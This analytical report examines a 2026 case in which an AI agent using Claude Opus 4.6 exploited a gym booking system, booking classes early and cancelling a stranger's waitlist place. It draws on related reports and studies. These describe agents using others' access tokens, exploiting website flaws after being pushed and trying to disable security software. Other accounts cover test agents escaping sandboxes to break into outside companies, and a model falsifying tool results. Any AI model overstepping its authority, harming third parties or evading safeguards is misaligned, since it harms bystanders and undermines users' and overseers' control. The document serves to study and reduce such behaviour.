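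The agent also stopped after one cancellation. A system trying only to satisfy the literal request would have cancelled all three places ahead of Bird, and nothing in the reports suggests that the server would have blocked this. Specification gaming can explain why a cancellation counted as a solution, but not why the agent stopped with two places still ahead of Bird.

### A question taken as an instruction

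The agent may have taken "is it possible?" as an order. That would explain why it acted at all, but an order to move Bird to the top would also have required three cancellations.

The agent may instead have taken the question literally and sent the command to find out whether it would work. With a live API, testing a cancellation carries it out. This reading fits both the single cancellation and the words "I tested this". However, the word "already" in the agent's message counts against it, since it suggests that more moves were to come.

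Recent models usually distinguish between a request for information and a request for action, at least when they only have to judge a proposed action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. The models had to choose between acting, asking for permission, asking for a missing fact and refusing. In one pair of scenarios, the proposed action is the same calendar change, but the user told the agent to move a meeting in one and only asked it to look for conflicts in the other. Across the 12 pairs of this kind, every model chose to act less often when the user had not requested the action, by 78 to 100 percentage points.

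Three human annotators who judged the same scenarios were more relaxed. In 8 of the 12 cases where the user had not requested the action, most of them still thought the agent should go ahead. Bird's question is harder to classify than these examples because it was about an action. The ten models included two Claude models, but not Opus 4.6.

### Rules that nobody states

Maarten Sap, who works on language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, said that developers train models to follow users' instructions, which sometimes conflict with other expectations, such as not hacking into systems. He was speaking to Tuquero (2026) for *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. People may leave such expectations unstated, as when someone sends a friend to queue for bread without telling the friend to leave the person in front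 alone.

The model had almost certainly learned the relevant rule. Its training text must have included many descriptions of queues, and in its own message it called the places "other people's reservations". After Bird objected, it apologized and promised to leave those places alone. Models readily apologize when a user complains, so the apology is weak evidence about what happened earlier. But it shows that the model could state the rule once the conversation turned to it.

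In Pochampally's second experiment, the models carried out 48 of the scenarios themselves with simulated tools. All ten stopped to ask the user less often than they had when judging a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. This gap could explain how a model can have a rule and not apply it. Opus 4.6 might well have said no if Bird had asked it whether it was all right to cancel a stranger's place. Three of the models also took tests in which a written policy settled the right answer, and they followed the policy almost perfectly.

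### Training that rewards finished tasks

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or person scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to high scores. If the score depends only on whether a booking succeeds, the model can learn to try every route to a booking without learning anything about the people who lose out as a result.

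Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, told Tuquero that some agents learn to be highly persistent in training and have sometimes looked for ways to cheat when given impossible tasks. Bird's request was close to impossible, because a member at position 4 can wait for others to drop out but has no proper way to jump to the top. A model with a strong habit of looking for some way to complete a task would have only improper methods left to try.

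Anthropic used reinforcement learning on Opus 4.6, but outsiders cannot see how the company scored the training tasks, so they cannot check whether any task rewarded this sort of behaviour.

The training explanation is compatible with the others. Training may have given the model a general habit of pressing on, and a loosely worded question and an unstated rule would then explain what that habit led to here. The public record best fits an agent that tried a live command to answer Bird's question and failed to apply a rule it could have stated.

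### What the full log would add

The public has seen only a few of the messages from the session. A full log would contain Bird's exact words, the standing instructions OpenClaw supplied, every command and every reply from the server. It might also contain the reasoning the model wrote before acting.

The log would show whether the agent considered asking Bird, whether it tried anything else first, and whether it picked position 1 because that place was ahead of his. It would also show how Bird reacted to the discovery about the booking window. If he praised the discovery, the agent had some reason to take his next question as an invitation to find another trick.

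The agent said the cancellation "went through", which is probably true, since Bird's own post describes the same flaw. The server's reply in the log would be much better evidence, because Anthropic found that Opus 4.6, like other recent models, sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed or returned something unexpected.

Even then, part of the question would stay open. A model's reasoning text does not always reflect what produced its actions. Anthropic saw no important cases of this in Opus 4.6 but described its methods for checking as limited. One session also cannot show how the model usually behaves. A researcher could test this by building a copy of the booking system, filling it with invented members and asking the model Bird's question a few hundred times. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Anthropic had not responded to Engadget's request for comment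 on the case.

### What Anthropic had reported about Opus 4.6

Two months before the gym booking, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was at times "overly agentic" and took risky actions without asking the user's permission. Some of the evidence came from employees who had used pre-release versions of the model at work.

One user asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, where it was not logged in. The model searched the company's systems, found an access token that it had identified as another user's, and used it. In another case, the model needed to search the company's internal documents but had no tool for that, so it found a token for the chat service Slack and posted a question in a public channel from its user's account. It also used a setting whose name included a warning that anyone using it for anything but its intended purpose would be fired. In a further case, it shut down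 all of a user's running programs because it thought one of them was broken.

The GitHub case closely resembles the gym case. The agent met an obstacle and could have asked its user, but it went ahead with something that, by its own account, belonged to somebody else.

Anthropic then tried to measure the tendency. Its testers set up tasks on a simulated computer, broke them so that the intended solution was impossible, and planted an obviously forbidden shortcut, such as a hidden API. Opus 4.6 took the planted shortcuts slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but it improvised other workarounds more often than earlier models. When a web page was broken, it frequently used "unintentionally exposed APIs", although it had been told to use only the page. Bird's agent also used an API instead of the buttons meant for members.

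Instructions against this behaviour did not stop Opus 4.6 in the computer tasks, but they helped with programming. On a set of impossible programming problems, the model cheated 50 per cent of the time with minimal instructions. The rate fell to 23 per cent when the testers told it not to write code that merely passed the tests and to say if a problem was unreasonable. The figures for Opus 4.5 were 55 and 35 per cent.

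Anthropic also reported that, in more than a hundred realistic programming scenarios, Opus 4.6 was more careful than Opus 4.5 about destructive actions such as overwriting a colleague's work, and more often warned users that a command would lose data. The company concluded that none of the problems were concerning. Opus 4.6 was therefore not unusually reckless by the standards of early 2026, but Anthropic had already seen it take the kind of action it took in the gym cancellation.

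### Irregular's simulated company

Other agents have gone much further than Bird's to complete ordinary office tasks. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, describes experiments by Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking abilities for the large AI developers. Irregular built a working computer network for a fictional firm and gave agents jobs such as looking up documents and maintaining backups. The agents ran on publicly available models, and their instructions did not mention security.

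In one scenario, a user asked for facts from a restricted report on the firm's internal website. The agent fetching the report got an "access denied" message and gave up. A second agent, whose instructions for supervising the first included "Do not take no for an answer!", kept demanding results. The first agent then looked for a weakness in the website's software, found one, used it to pose as an administrator, and returned the restricted facts.

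In another scenario, an agent managing a backup server was asked to download a file that turned out to be malicious. The server's security software blocked it. The agent was likely to refuse to continue then, but in some runs it tried to switch the protection off, and in one it downloaded the file.

Irregular identifies four conditions that seemed to contribute. The agents could run any command, their instructions urged them on, they met obstacles such as error messages, and in the first scenario two agents kept pushing each other. Bird's agent probably had the same freedom to run commands, and the waitlist was a kind of obstacle. But the reports don't mention a second agent, and nothing suggests that Bird pressured the agent.

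Irregular's results are less surprising than its summary suggests, because the instructions were pushy. Telling an agent to work around every obstacle gives it some encouragement to attack the obstacle, even if nobody mentions hacking. The experiments also show what agents can do under these conditions, but don't measure how often they do it in normal use. The gym case adds an example with much less encouragement, although the flaw was also much easier to exploit.

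### How often agents exceed their instructions

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often agents do more than their users authorized. They collected 44 real cases of this and developed them into 286 tasks in a simulated environment. For each task, they specified in advance which action would overstep the user's instruction. They left that action technically possible but made sure the agent could finish the task without it.

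They ran every task on four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of the runs, ranging from 10.5 per cent for the best combination to 26.6 per cent for the worst. The rate was practically the same among completed tasks, at 19.1 per cent, so finishing the job was no sign of good conduct.

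The agents overstepped almost as often at high reasoning effort (19.1 per cent of runs) as at low effort (19.3 per cent), which counts against the idea that Bird's agent only needed to think for longer. Zhang and colleagues also compared 87 pairs of tasks in which the agent faced either an everyday pressure or a malicious instruction planted in its surroundings. The everyday pressures led to more overstepping, at 23.5 per cent against 17.6 per cent. The gym case involved everyday pressure, because nobody had tried to trick the agent.

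A simulated user was available in every run to answer the agent's questions. Agents overstepped in 14.0 per cent of the runs where they asked something before finishing, and in 21.6 per cent of the others. Asking probably explains only part of the gap. The simulated user refused any proposal to overstep, and a real user might have agreed. Agents may also ask more often on tasks where the boundary is easier to see.

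Zhang and colleagues' results are better evidence that the problem is widespread than of how often it happens in everyday use. Every one of the 24 combinations they tested overstepped in at least a tenth of its runs. They also write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go beyond what the user authorized on one of them. That claim is too strong, because they built the tasks from cases where agents had already gone wrong, and each task puts some pressure on the agent to do so again. The rate for everyday errands is probably lower. They also did not test Opus 4.6 or OpenClaw.

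*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies the ways people's dealings with agents go wrong, calls this kind of failure a "boundary violation", meaning that the agent does more than the user understood they had delegated. Both works define the fault by the user's instruction, which leaves out the harm to the displaced member. That person had delegated nothing and would have lost just as much if Bird had approved the cancellation.

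*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found 30 examples in which an agent's effects on third parties were clearly visible, but the people affected were rarely notified or able to challenge the action. Nobody has reported that the member who lost their place on the gym waitlist was notified.

### The break-ins during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

The gym story became news during a run of much more serious incidents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and stole data over several days. OpenAI had put the agents in a closed environment without internet access and had reduced its models' guardrails on cybersecurity tasks, according to Tuquero. The agents found a way online and targeted Hugging Face because they had concluded it would have the solution to their test.

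The agents acted together. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages in one week on an improvised message board, and that about 700 were involved in the attack. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* adds that OpenAI staff once accidentally wiped the board while dealing with a server outage. The agents found another way to communicate within two days.

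This is a clearer example of specification gaming than the gym case. The task was meant to test the agent's ability, so copying the solution defeated its purpose. The cancellation, by contrast, slightly improved Bird's chances of getting into the class, which was what he wanted.

Anthropic's models also entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Tuquero's article of 2 September mentions three organizations, and Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

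The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident. On 28 July its staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action" by agents against real people and organizations. The institute runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to find out what the models can do.

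Axios points out that in all of these cases a person supplied the goal and the agents improvised the means. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and Bird did not tell his agent to cancel anyone's place. Axios attributes the gym cancellation to the same relentless search for a way past obstacles, in a less sophisticated form. The public record of the gym case shows little searching. The agent got round the booking window within minutes, and the reports mention only one attempt at a cancellation, which worked.

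The attacks on outside companies took far more skill than one unauthorized request to a server that did not check ownership, and they did far more damage. The agents behind them were also taking hacking tests, in several cases with some safeguards switched off, so it is not very surprising that they hacked something. The main failure was in what they attacked. Bird's agent was doing a consumer errand, using a model that anyone could buy access to.

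The gym agent also had less excuse than Anthropic's models. Anthropic had told its models that the targets were simulated, whereas Bird's agent, as far as has been reported, had no reason to doubt that the people on the waitlist were real. The laboratory incidents are therefore a better guide to how much harm agents can do, while the gym case is more relevant to what an ordinary user might see.

### Whether the agent was malicious

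Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Tuquero that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions not explicitly set out in their instructions. That description fits most of what agents do, since people use them to avoid spelling out the steps. His larger worry was that agents are becoming more capable of pursuing their objectives and so cause more harm when they pursue them badly.

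Russell also told Tuquero that such behaviour was like that of a chess program that beats him. He might dislike losing, but the program is only "pursuing its objectives". Likewise, the agent needed no ill will to remove the displaced member. The comparison fits less well on rules. A chess program considers only legal moves because its programmers wrote the rules into it. The gym's server had no rule against removing strangers from a waitlist, and the agent did not apply one itself.

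Bird came to a similar view in April: "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful." The first claim is easy to accept, because the agent told him straight away what it had done and nothing in its messages suggests hostility or an attempt to hide the cancellation.

The second sentence is true only from Bird's point of view. He wrote that the agent's generous permissions "gave it room to overachieve", which understates what happened, since the agent cancelled a stranger's place to move him up one place on the waitlist for a full class. He also wrote that Opus 4.6 had found the flaw "accidentally". That may be a fair description of the discovery, since he had asked only for a booking, but not of the cancellation, for which the agent had to send a command identifying one particular person's place.

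## From a company blog post to world news: April to August 2026

Bird published the story himself in an April post on Affinda's website, four months before it became news. Most of the post is about Mythos, a stronger Anthropic model than the one he had used. Anthropic had just announced Mythos but was not releasing it to the public because, as Bird put it, the company thought it was too dangerous. Only a small group of partners could use it, to look for software vulnerabilities.

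Bird cited the gym incident as a reason to take such fears seriously. He argued that a model that gets better at programming also gets better at breaking into software, since both depend on understanding a lot of code and noticing where it is inconsistent. He said Anthropic put Mythos about 40 per cent above Opus 4.6 on the benchmarks it cared about, and asked what Mythos would find if Opus 4.6 could come across a flaw in a major provider's system while booking Pilates. His argument depended only on the agent having discovered the flaw, whether or not it had also used the flaw against another member.

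The post seems to have attracted little attention. The BBC credited the ABC with bringing the event to light, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists no reports published between Bird's post and the ABC's story.

### Two days in August

The ABC published Cam Wilson's report on 10 August. Wilson had interviewed Bird and had images of his chat with the agent, so the report contained much that the April post did not, including the cancellation. Outlets that based their stories on the report called Bird only "Andrew" and described his employer as an Australian company that sells AI products.

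The technology site Android Authority had published Sharma's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026) by mid-afternoon Melbourne time. Willison (2026) posted the agent's message about the cancellation the same day, and Cyber Daily, Engadget, Tom's Hardware and Gizmodo ran articles. The BBC and Axios followed on 11 August, as did IBTimes UK with *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* (2026) and PCWPlus, in Hungarian, with *Egy AI-ügynök meghackelte egy edzőterem várólistáját, hogy időpontot foglalhasson gazdájának*. By 12 August, Express News in Pakistan had run *Rogue AI agent hacks gym* (2026) in Urdu, in its section for strange news.

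The timing helped the story spread. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently admitted that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, and Cyber Daily opened its article by saying that autonomous cyber attacks were "big right now". A gym waitlist was also much easier to picture than an attack on a company that hosts AI models.

By 11 August the BBC was using Bird's full name and quoting from his post. He declined its request for an interview, saying he was "unavailable to participate". Archived copies of the post survive, but the BBC reported, in the text that SigmaLive reprinted, that he had deleted the original and had not explained why.

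Most outlets added little reporting of their own, but Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, asked OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, for his reaction. He called it a "pretty fun" case that showed how powerful agents can be, and said it could happen with other agent software. He also noted that nobody had specified the exact Claude model, and said the latest models from the leading laboratories would usually refuse to behave this way.

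Bird's post and Willison's both name the model as Opus 4.6. It was six months old by August, so Steinberger's remark about the latest models may have been true that month. But the remark offers little reassurance about April, when Opus 4.6 was one of the latest models. Steinberger also had an obvious stake in how people saw OpenClaw.

### Where the accounts differ

Nearly all of the articles draw on the same ABC report, but they disagree on several details. Gizmodo's *An AI Hacked Into a Gym to Secure a Spot* (Dellinger, 2026) leaves out Bird's question about the waitlist, so the agent seems to have acted more independently than it did.

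| Account | Date | How far ahead the agent could book | What Bird asked about the waitlist | Cancellation | Bird's job | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird's post | April | Months | Not mentioned | Possible | Not stated; post is on Affinda's site | Not mentioned |
| ABC, as others quote it | 10 August | Both "months" and "several weeks" | Whether it was possible to move him to the top | Took place | Works for a company that sells AI products | Third |
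| Cyber Daily | 10 August | Weeks | To see if it could find a better slot | Took place | Works at an AI firm | Third |
| Sharma | 10 August | Months | If it could move him up | Took place | Employee of an AI company | Third |
| Dellinger | 10 August | Several weeks | Not mentioned | Took place | Employee of an AI company | Third |
| Tom's Hardware | 10 August | Far beyond the limit | If there was a way to move up | Took place | Employee of an AI firm | Third |
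| BBC, reprinted by SigmaLive | 11 August | Months | "Wondered if" it could move him up | Took place | "Runs" an AI document company | Third |
| Men's Fitness | Undated | Weeks | Whether it was possible to move him higher | Took place | Head of AI at Affinda | Not stated |

The disagreement over weeks and months started with the ABC. The opening of its article, which Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes, has "months", but a later paragraph has "several weeks". A reader of Schneier's blog spotted the mismatch on 19 August, by which time each outlet had picked one or the other. The number of outlets that chose "months" doesn't matter, since they were copying from the same page. Bird's own post, which also has "months", is better evidence because he wrote it soon after the event. Both figures could also be right. If the server did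 not check the date, the agent could book any class on the timetable, and "several weeks" may describe the classes it first offered him.

The ABC's wording on the waitlist is the safest because the other versions paraphrase it. Bird's new position was third, according to the agent's message. The headline of Reed (2026), *Andrew Bird's OpenClaw Booking Hack Reached No. 1 Waitlist Spot*, puts him first, but that was the position of the person the agent removed.

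The BBC probably confused Bird's job as head of AI at a company with running it. The outlets that relayed the ABC's report describe him as an employee. In his post, Bird called the bot "a practical little automation" and denied that it was a research project, which suggests that he had not been looking for this kind of behaviour, although NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System, Books Slot And Removes User* describes the agent as one he "was testing".

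The difference between a possible cancellation and a real one is more important, but the two accounts are compatible. Bird's April wording, that the bot "could cancel" other members' reservations, does not rule out that it had already cancelled one, and a successful cancellation would explain how he knew it could. His later statement that he had not meant to cancel anybody's place only makes sense if he believed the agent had done so.

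### When it happened

The BBC dates the event to April, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* gives 30 April. That date is hard to reconcile with Bird's post, in which he wrote that Anthropic's Mythos announcement had struck him forcefully "this week". Anthropic made the announcement in early April. If Bird published the post that week, the gym booking had already happened, and 30 April is about three weeks too late. The database's editor may have used the last day of the month because the exact day was unknown, but the entry gives no reason.

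The booking most likely happened in late March or early April. Bird wrote that he had built the bot "recently", which leaves the exact date open, but the booking cannot have happened before 5 February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

Some retellings put the event much closer to its publication. Sharma wrote that a week after the gym incident, Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins at three organizations, which would put the booking in July. PBS, which carried Tuquero's article on agents that hack, dates the booking to August. Bird had written about the gym agent months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the later dates make it look like part of the summer's run of incidents.

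### Whether it happened at all

Some readers doubted the whole story, most often because Bird worked for an AI company. According to Information Age, the most upvoted commenter in a Reddit thread pointed out that "the bloke himself sells AI products" and took his claims with "a huge grain of salt". A commenter on Schneier's blog objected that the story came from somebody with a financial interest in overselling AI. Dellinger was careful not to accuse Bird of lying, but found it fitting that an employee of an AI company was making news about the dangers of AI "(read: power)". He compared this with the large laboratories' use of security incidents as marketing.

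The suspicion is reasonable. Bird's post was on the website of a company that sells AI, and in it he told readers that agents were risky because they were powerful, and worth using anyway. A frightening story about a capable product can also be good advertising. Andrew Kay of Illumio, a security company, made the same point to Information Age about the laboratories' disclosures, which he said had worked as "highly effective hype marketing" as well as responsible disclosure. (Illumio sells protection against breaches, so it too benefits when people worry about them.)

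But Bird's conduct in August does not look much like a publicity campaign. The early coverage left out his surname and his employer, he turned down the BBC, and the post was gone from Affinda's website just as the story drew international attention. A motive to exaggerate is also only a reason to look for better evidence, and is little help in judging whether this event took place.

Forum users also thought that the April post read as if a language model had drafted it, and one cited a result from Pangram, a program that estimates whether text is machine-written. Some then asked whether the event had happened.

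They may well be right that a model drafted the post. It is full of short denials followed by short assertions, such as "Not panic. Unease.", which are common in text from language models. It also contains the misspelling "other members's reservations", which a model would be unlikely to produce, so a person probably wrote or edited at least some of it. But a detector measures only style, so its result is not evidence about whether a gym booking took place. The head of AI at a technology company might easily ask a model to turn true notes into a blog post.

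Machine drafting weakens the post as evidence on small points. A model that expands notes can add a plausible detail that its user never supplied and may not notice. For example, the post's description of the disclosure email deserves less confidence than it would if Bird were known to have written every word.

The main evidence for the story therefore came out in August, when Bird answered a reporter's questions and the ABC published images of the chat. Information Age reproduces one of these images, in which Bird and the agent discuss the technical side of the hack. The agent's failure to undo the cancellation also fits the April post, in which Bird mentioned both broken and working mutations.

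This agreement is only moderately strong evidence, because someone faking the chat could have written it to match the post. But the fake would have needed some care, and someone inventing a story to advertise AI could have made himself look better than Bird, who came across as a little careless. The story was also not very impressive, since the flaw was common and the agent moved Bird up only one place.

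The booking provider declined to discuss security matters when the ABC asked about the flaw. Its answer neither confirms nor contradicts Bird, because companies often respond that way whether or not a claim is true. The provider also had little reason to defend itself, since the ABC did not name it.

The event probably happened much as Bird described it. However, every published account of what the agent did comes from Bird or from messages he supplied, so repetition by more outlets is not further evidence. PBS later retold the story without new evidence, and nobody seems to have published a server record, a complete log of the chat or a statement from the gym. A dated copy of the email to the booking provider would help a great deal, because the company could confirm that it received the email without revealing anything about its members.

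### "The first known Australian autonomous cyber attack"

The ABC's headline called the event the "first known Australian autonomous cyber attack". The article more cautiously described an accidental hack, the "first known Australian case of an emerging risk" from AI that behaves in unexpected ways. The headline's claim spread more widely than the article's description. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* and Sharma both repeated it as fact, and Axios called the event "Australia's first known autonomous AI hack". Information Age qualified the claim with "reportedly".

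"First known" means only that no earlier case had been reported. Dellinger thought this was "almost certainly not" the first time an agent had run wild in Australia, though it might be the first time someone had come forward. That seems right, because many people were running OpenClaw by April, and a user whose agent jumped a queue might never notice or might choose not to report it.

Dellinger also listed earlier cases in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a Meta executive's entire inbox and a coding assistant at Amazon reportedly caused an outage by deleting the system it was supposed to fix. Those agents damaged the property of the people or companies using them, whereas Bird's took something from a stranger on another company's server, so the word "attack" fits his case a little better.

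"Cyber attack" is still an imperfect fit, because it usually suggests somebody who means to do harm, and Bird did not. On Slashdot, one reader insisted that there had been no hack because the agent had done exactly what Bird told it to do. Another replied that hacking means making software do something its designers did not intend, and that it need not be difficult. By that definition this was a hack, and Bird used the word himself in the title of his post. In its notice, ASD used the milder terms "incident" and "unapproved modifications".

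The agent chose its method without asking, so "autonomous" is accurate for that part. The word fits the whole episode less well, because Bird set the agent to work, heard about the first flaw and then brought up the waitlist. "Australian" describes Bird and his gym more than the computers involved, since nobody has said where the provider's server was.

The BBC wrote that the incident "is not considered a serious cyber-attack", without attributing that judgment to anyone. This is consistent with the ABC's headline, since a first case can be trivial, but a reader who saw only the headline would probably have imagined something much worse than a lost place on a waitlist. TechSpot's wording was better because it claimed no more than the evidence supports and left out the word "attack". It described the incident as Australia's "first reported example" of an agent independently exploiting a live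 system during a routine task.

### How the incident databases recorded it

Two public databases have entries on the case. The AI Incident Database lists it as number 1642, with "reportedly" in the title. The entry names Anthropic, Steinberger and developers of such systems in general as the alleged makers of the AI, and Bird as its alleged deployer, the person who set it to work.

The entry lists many more harmed parties than the evidence justifies. Only the displaced member is known to have lost anything, but the list also includes gym members, users of online booking systems, users of AI agents and users of OpenClaw. The entry names gym booking software and GraphQL APIs among the "implicated AI systems", although neither is AI. It doesn't list the company that left out the authorization check as a developer or deployer, so those fields alone give a lopsided idea of who was involved.

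The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that collects news about AI and sorts it into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it could occur. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* classes the case as an incident. A language model wrote the explanation, and the page carries a warning not to treat it as the OECD's official view.

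The classification is sensible, because someone did lose a place, but the reasoning behind it is muddled. According to the explanation, the misuse "can indirectly harm" other users by denying them fair access, but according to its next sentence, the use of AI has "directly led to this harm". The explanation also treats the damage as harm to a community and focuses on the early bookings, although the clearest harm was to one person on a waitlist. The entry lists reputational harm too, without identifying whose reputation suffered. The gym and the booking provider seem unlikely candidates, since their names are still not public.

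## Official advice and the safeguards proposed in August 2026

In its notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) classed the incident as specification gaming. It listed ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries and the ability to exploit software flaws as other reasons agents take unsafe actions. All of these fit the case. Bird's question about the waitlist was ambiguous, and the booking server did not enforce the booking window or members' rights over their own places.

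ASD advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority, and to review, approve and monitor what they do. The advice on low-risk tasks would not have stopped Bird, because booking a gym class looks like one. The harm came from the agent's method, which he could not have known when he assigned the task. The advice on review is more useful, since ASD singled out situations where an agent deals with third-party services or other users, and the cancellation involved both. ASD did not explain in the notice how someone at home would set up such a review, but it promised more guidance for individuals.

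ASD warned operators of online services that agents might find and exploit flaws "at speed and scale". It told software developers to scan their products for vulnerabilities and use appropriate authentication. Neither measure fully addresses the gym's flaw, which was in authorization, because scanners often miss such flaws and authentication only verifies who a user is. The 2023 advisory from ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre was more precise about such flaws.

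AUSCERT, an Australian computer emergency response team, discussed the incident in its *Week in review* (2026) on 14 August. It repeated the "first known case" description and connected the incident to the "alignment problem", the difficulty of keeping AI systems within human intentions and boundaries. It noted that liability was unclear and called the case a reminder for businesses and consumers, but recommended no particular safeguard.

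### The guidance for organisations

The notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) refers readers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which ASD's cyber security centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. ASD released this guidance on 1 May, probably a few weeks after the gym booking, so Bird could not have followed it. It is also meant for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies, which have staff to carry it out. Bird had set up his agent himself and would have had to carry out the guidance alone.

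The agencies recommend giving an agent explicit "do-not-do" rules along with its objectives, and backing those rules with constraints that the agent cannot override. They want an agent to stop when a situation is uncertain and refer it to a person. People should approve any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are.

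The gym case shows why the agencies don't let an agent decide which actions need approval. The agent asked Bird to approve an email but not a cancellation. If Bird had required approval for every cancellation, the agent would not have had to judge whether to ask.

### The TechRadar prompt

Graham Barlow, who edits AI coverage at the technology site TechRadar, proposed a simpler safeguard on 10 August. The headline of TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* suggests that he had tried the waitlist request on Claude and OpenClaw, but the article reports no test. Barlow retells the ABC's story and offers a short instruction that he now adds to his own prompts. It has four parts, which bear on the two incidents differently:

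| Instruction to the agent | Early bookings | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the options an ordinary user has | Forbidden, if the app did not offer those dates | Forbidden, if the app let members cancel only their own places |
| Do not get round restrictions or exploit flaws | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do not change another person's booking or account | Not covered | Forbidden, if a waitlist place counts as a booking |
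| Ask before doing anything irreversible | Not covered, since Bird could cancel his own bookings | Agent must ask, if it knows that it cannot undo the action |

As written, the prompt covers everything that went wrong. The rule about irreversible actions is the weakest part, because the agent may not have known beforehand that it could not restore the displaced member. It told Bird this only after he had asked it to restore them. The rule about ordinary options is easier to follow, since an agent can see whether a page has a button for something without working out whether the server has a flaw.

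The wording has a loophole because the phrase "without asking me first" comes at the end of the list of forbidden actions, and an agent could read it as applying to all of them. It might then ask Bird whether to cancel somebody else's place and treat his yes as enough.

The prompt would have inconvenienced Bird very little. His agent could still have booked a class the moment the window opened, sparing him the page reloading he complained about. He would have lost only the early bookings and his one-place gain on the waitlist.

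Barlow acknowledged that one extra sentence would not solve the wider problem and wrote that the companies that build agents also need to stop them from exploiting flaws.

### How reliably agents follow written rules

Agents break rules less often when the user states them. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks that they could not finish without breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still lacked a required signature. Across 12 models, agents broke the rule in 4.7 per cent of runs when the user stated it in the request, and in 32.2 per cent when they had to find it in the organisation's documents.

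The researchers then told the agents to keep going until the task was done, and sent up to six reminders when they stopped early. The rates rose to 8.5 and 43.6 per cent. Ignorance of the rules explains very little of this, because in 98.3 per cent of the document violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it began using the work tools.

These tasks, like Bird's request to move to the top, had no permitted solution. A gym's booking rules are normally in its terms or its app, where an agent may read them and still ignore them. Barlow's prompt puts them in the user's own request. On Lee and colleagues' figures, that is a large improvement, but an agent under pressure to finish still breaks the rules in roughly one of every 12 runs. Some of the 12 models tested did far worse than others, and none was a Claude model.

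*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on harmless programming chores, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, running in the company's programming tool Claude Code, went beyond the permitted scope in 15.8 per cent of runs. When the prompt spelled out the scope, the rate fell to 3.9 per cent. For another model, the benefit shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 in a larger set of tasks where the researchers also varied the wording and other details. A written boundary can help, but how much depends heavily on the task.

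The prompt might have failed in Bird's case, which inspired it, because instructions had done little to restrain Bird's model, Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's computer tests. Anthropic called that result concerning because previous models had not behaved this way.

Newer models may follow restrictions more reliably. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* describes 840 runs in July 2026 with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The agents never used the forbidden tool, even when they learned that using it would count towards their target. But the work was routine, and finding no violations in a group of 84 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.5 per cent.

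Agents also follow some kinds of instruction more reliably than others. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, 30.6 per cent of failed attempts got the right result but violated an instruction. Many of these violations concerned the form of an answer, which is less serious than cancelling a stranger's booking. Others concerned when to ask the user, a step that Bird's agent skipped.

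Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes an agent that began deleting messages from an AI safety researcher's inbox even though she had told it to "confirm before acting". It did not stop when she told it to. This is probably the deleted inbox that Dellinger mentioned in his article on the gym case.

### Approval before an action

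An approval step is part of the software around the model. When the model produces a tool call, the software holds it, shows it to the user and runs it only if the user agrees. The step therefore still applies when the model fails to follow an instruction.

OpenClaw had this feature when Bird made his booking. An April copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* compares it to a safety interlock. A command runs only if the general policy, a list of permitted commands and, where required, the user all allow it. But the feature was off by default, and Bird may not have turned it on.

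If Bird's agent had asked him to confirm the cancellation, his answer would have depended partly on how it presented the request. OpenClaw's confirmation dialog shows the command and its inputs, so Bird might have seen a web request with the name of a mutation and a long identifier, but no mention of a person at the top of a waitlist. As head of AI at a technology company, he might have worked out what it meant, but many gym members would not.

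With a clear question, Bird would probably have refused the cancellation, but he might well have let the early bookings through.

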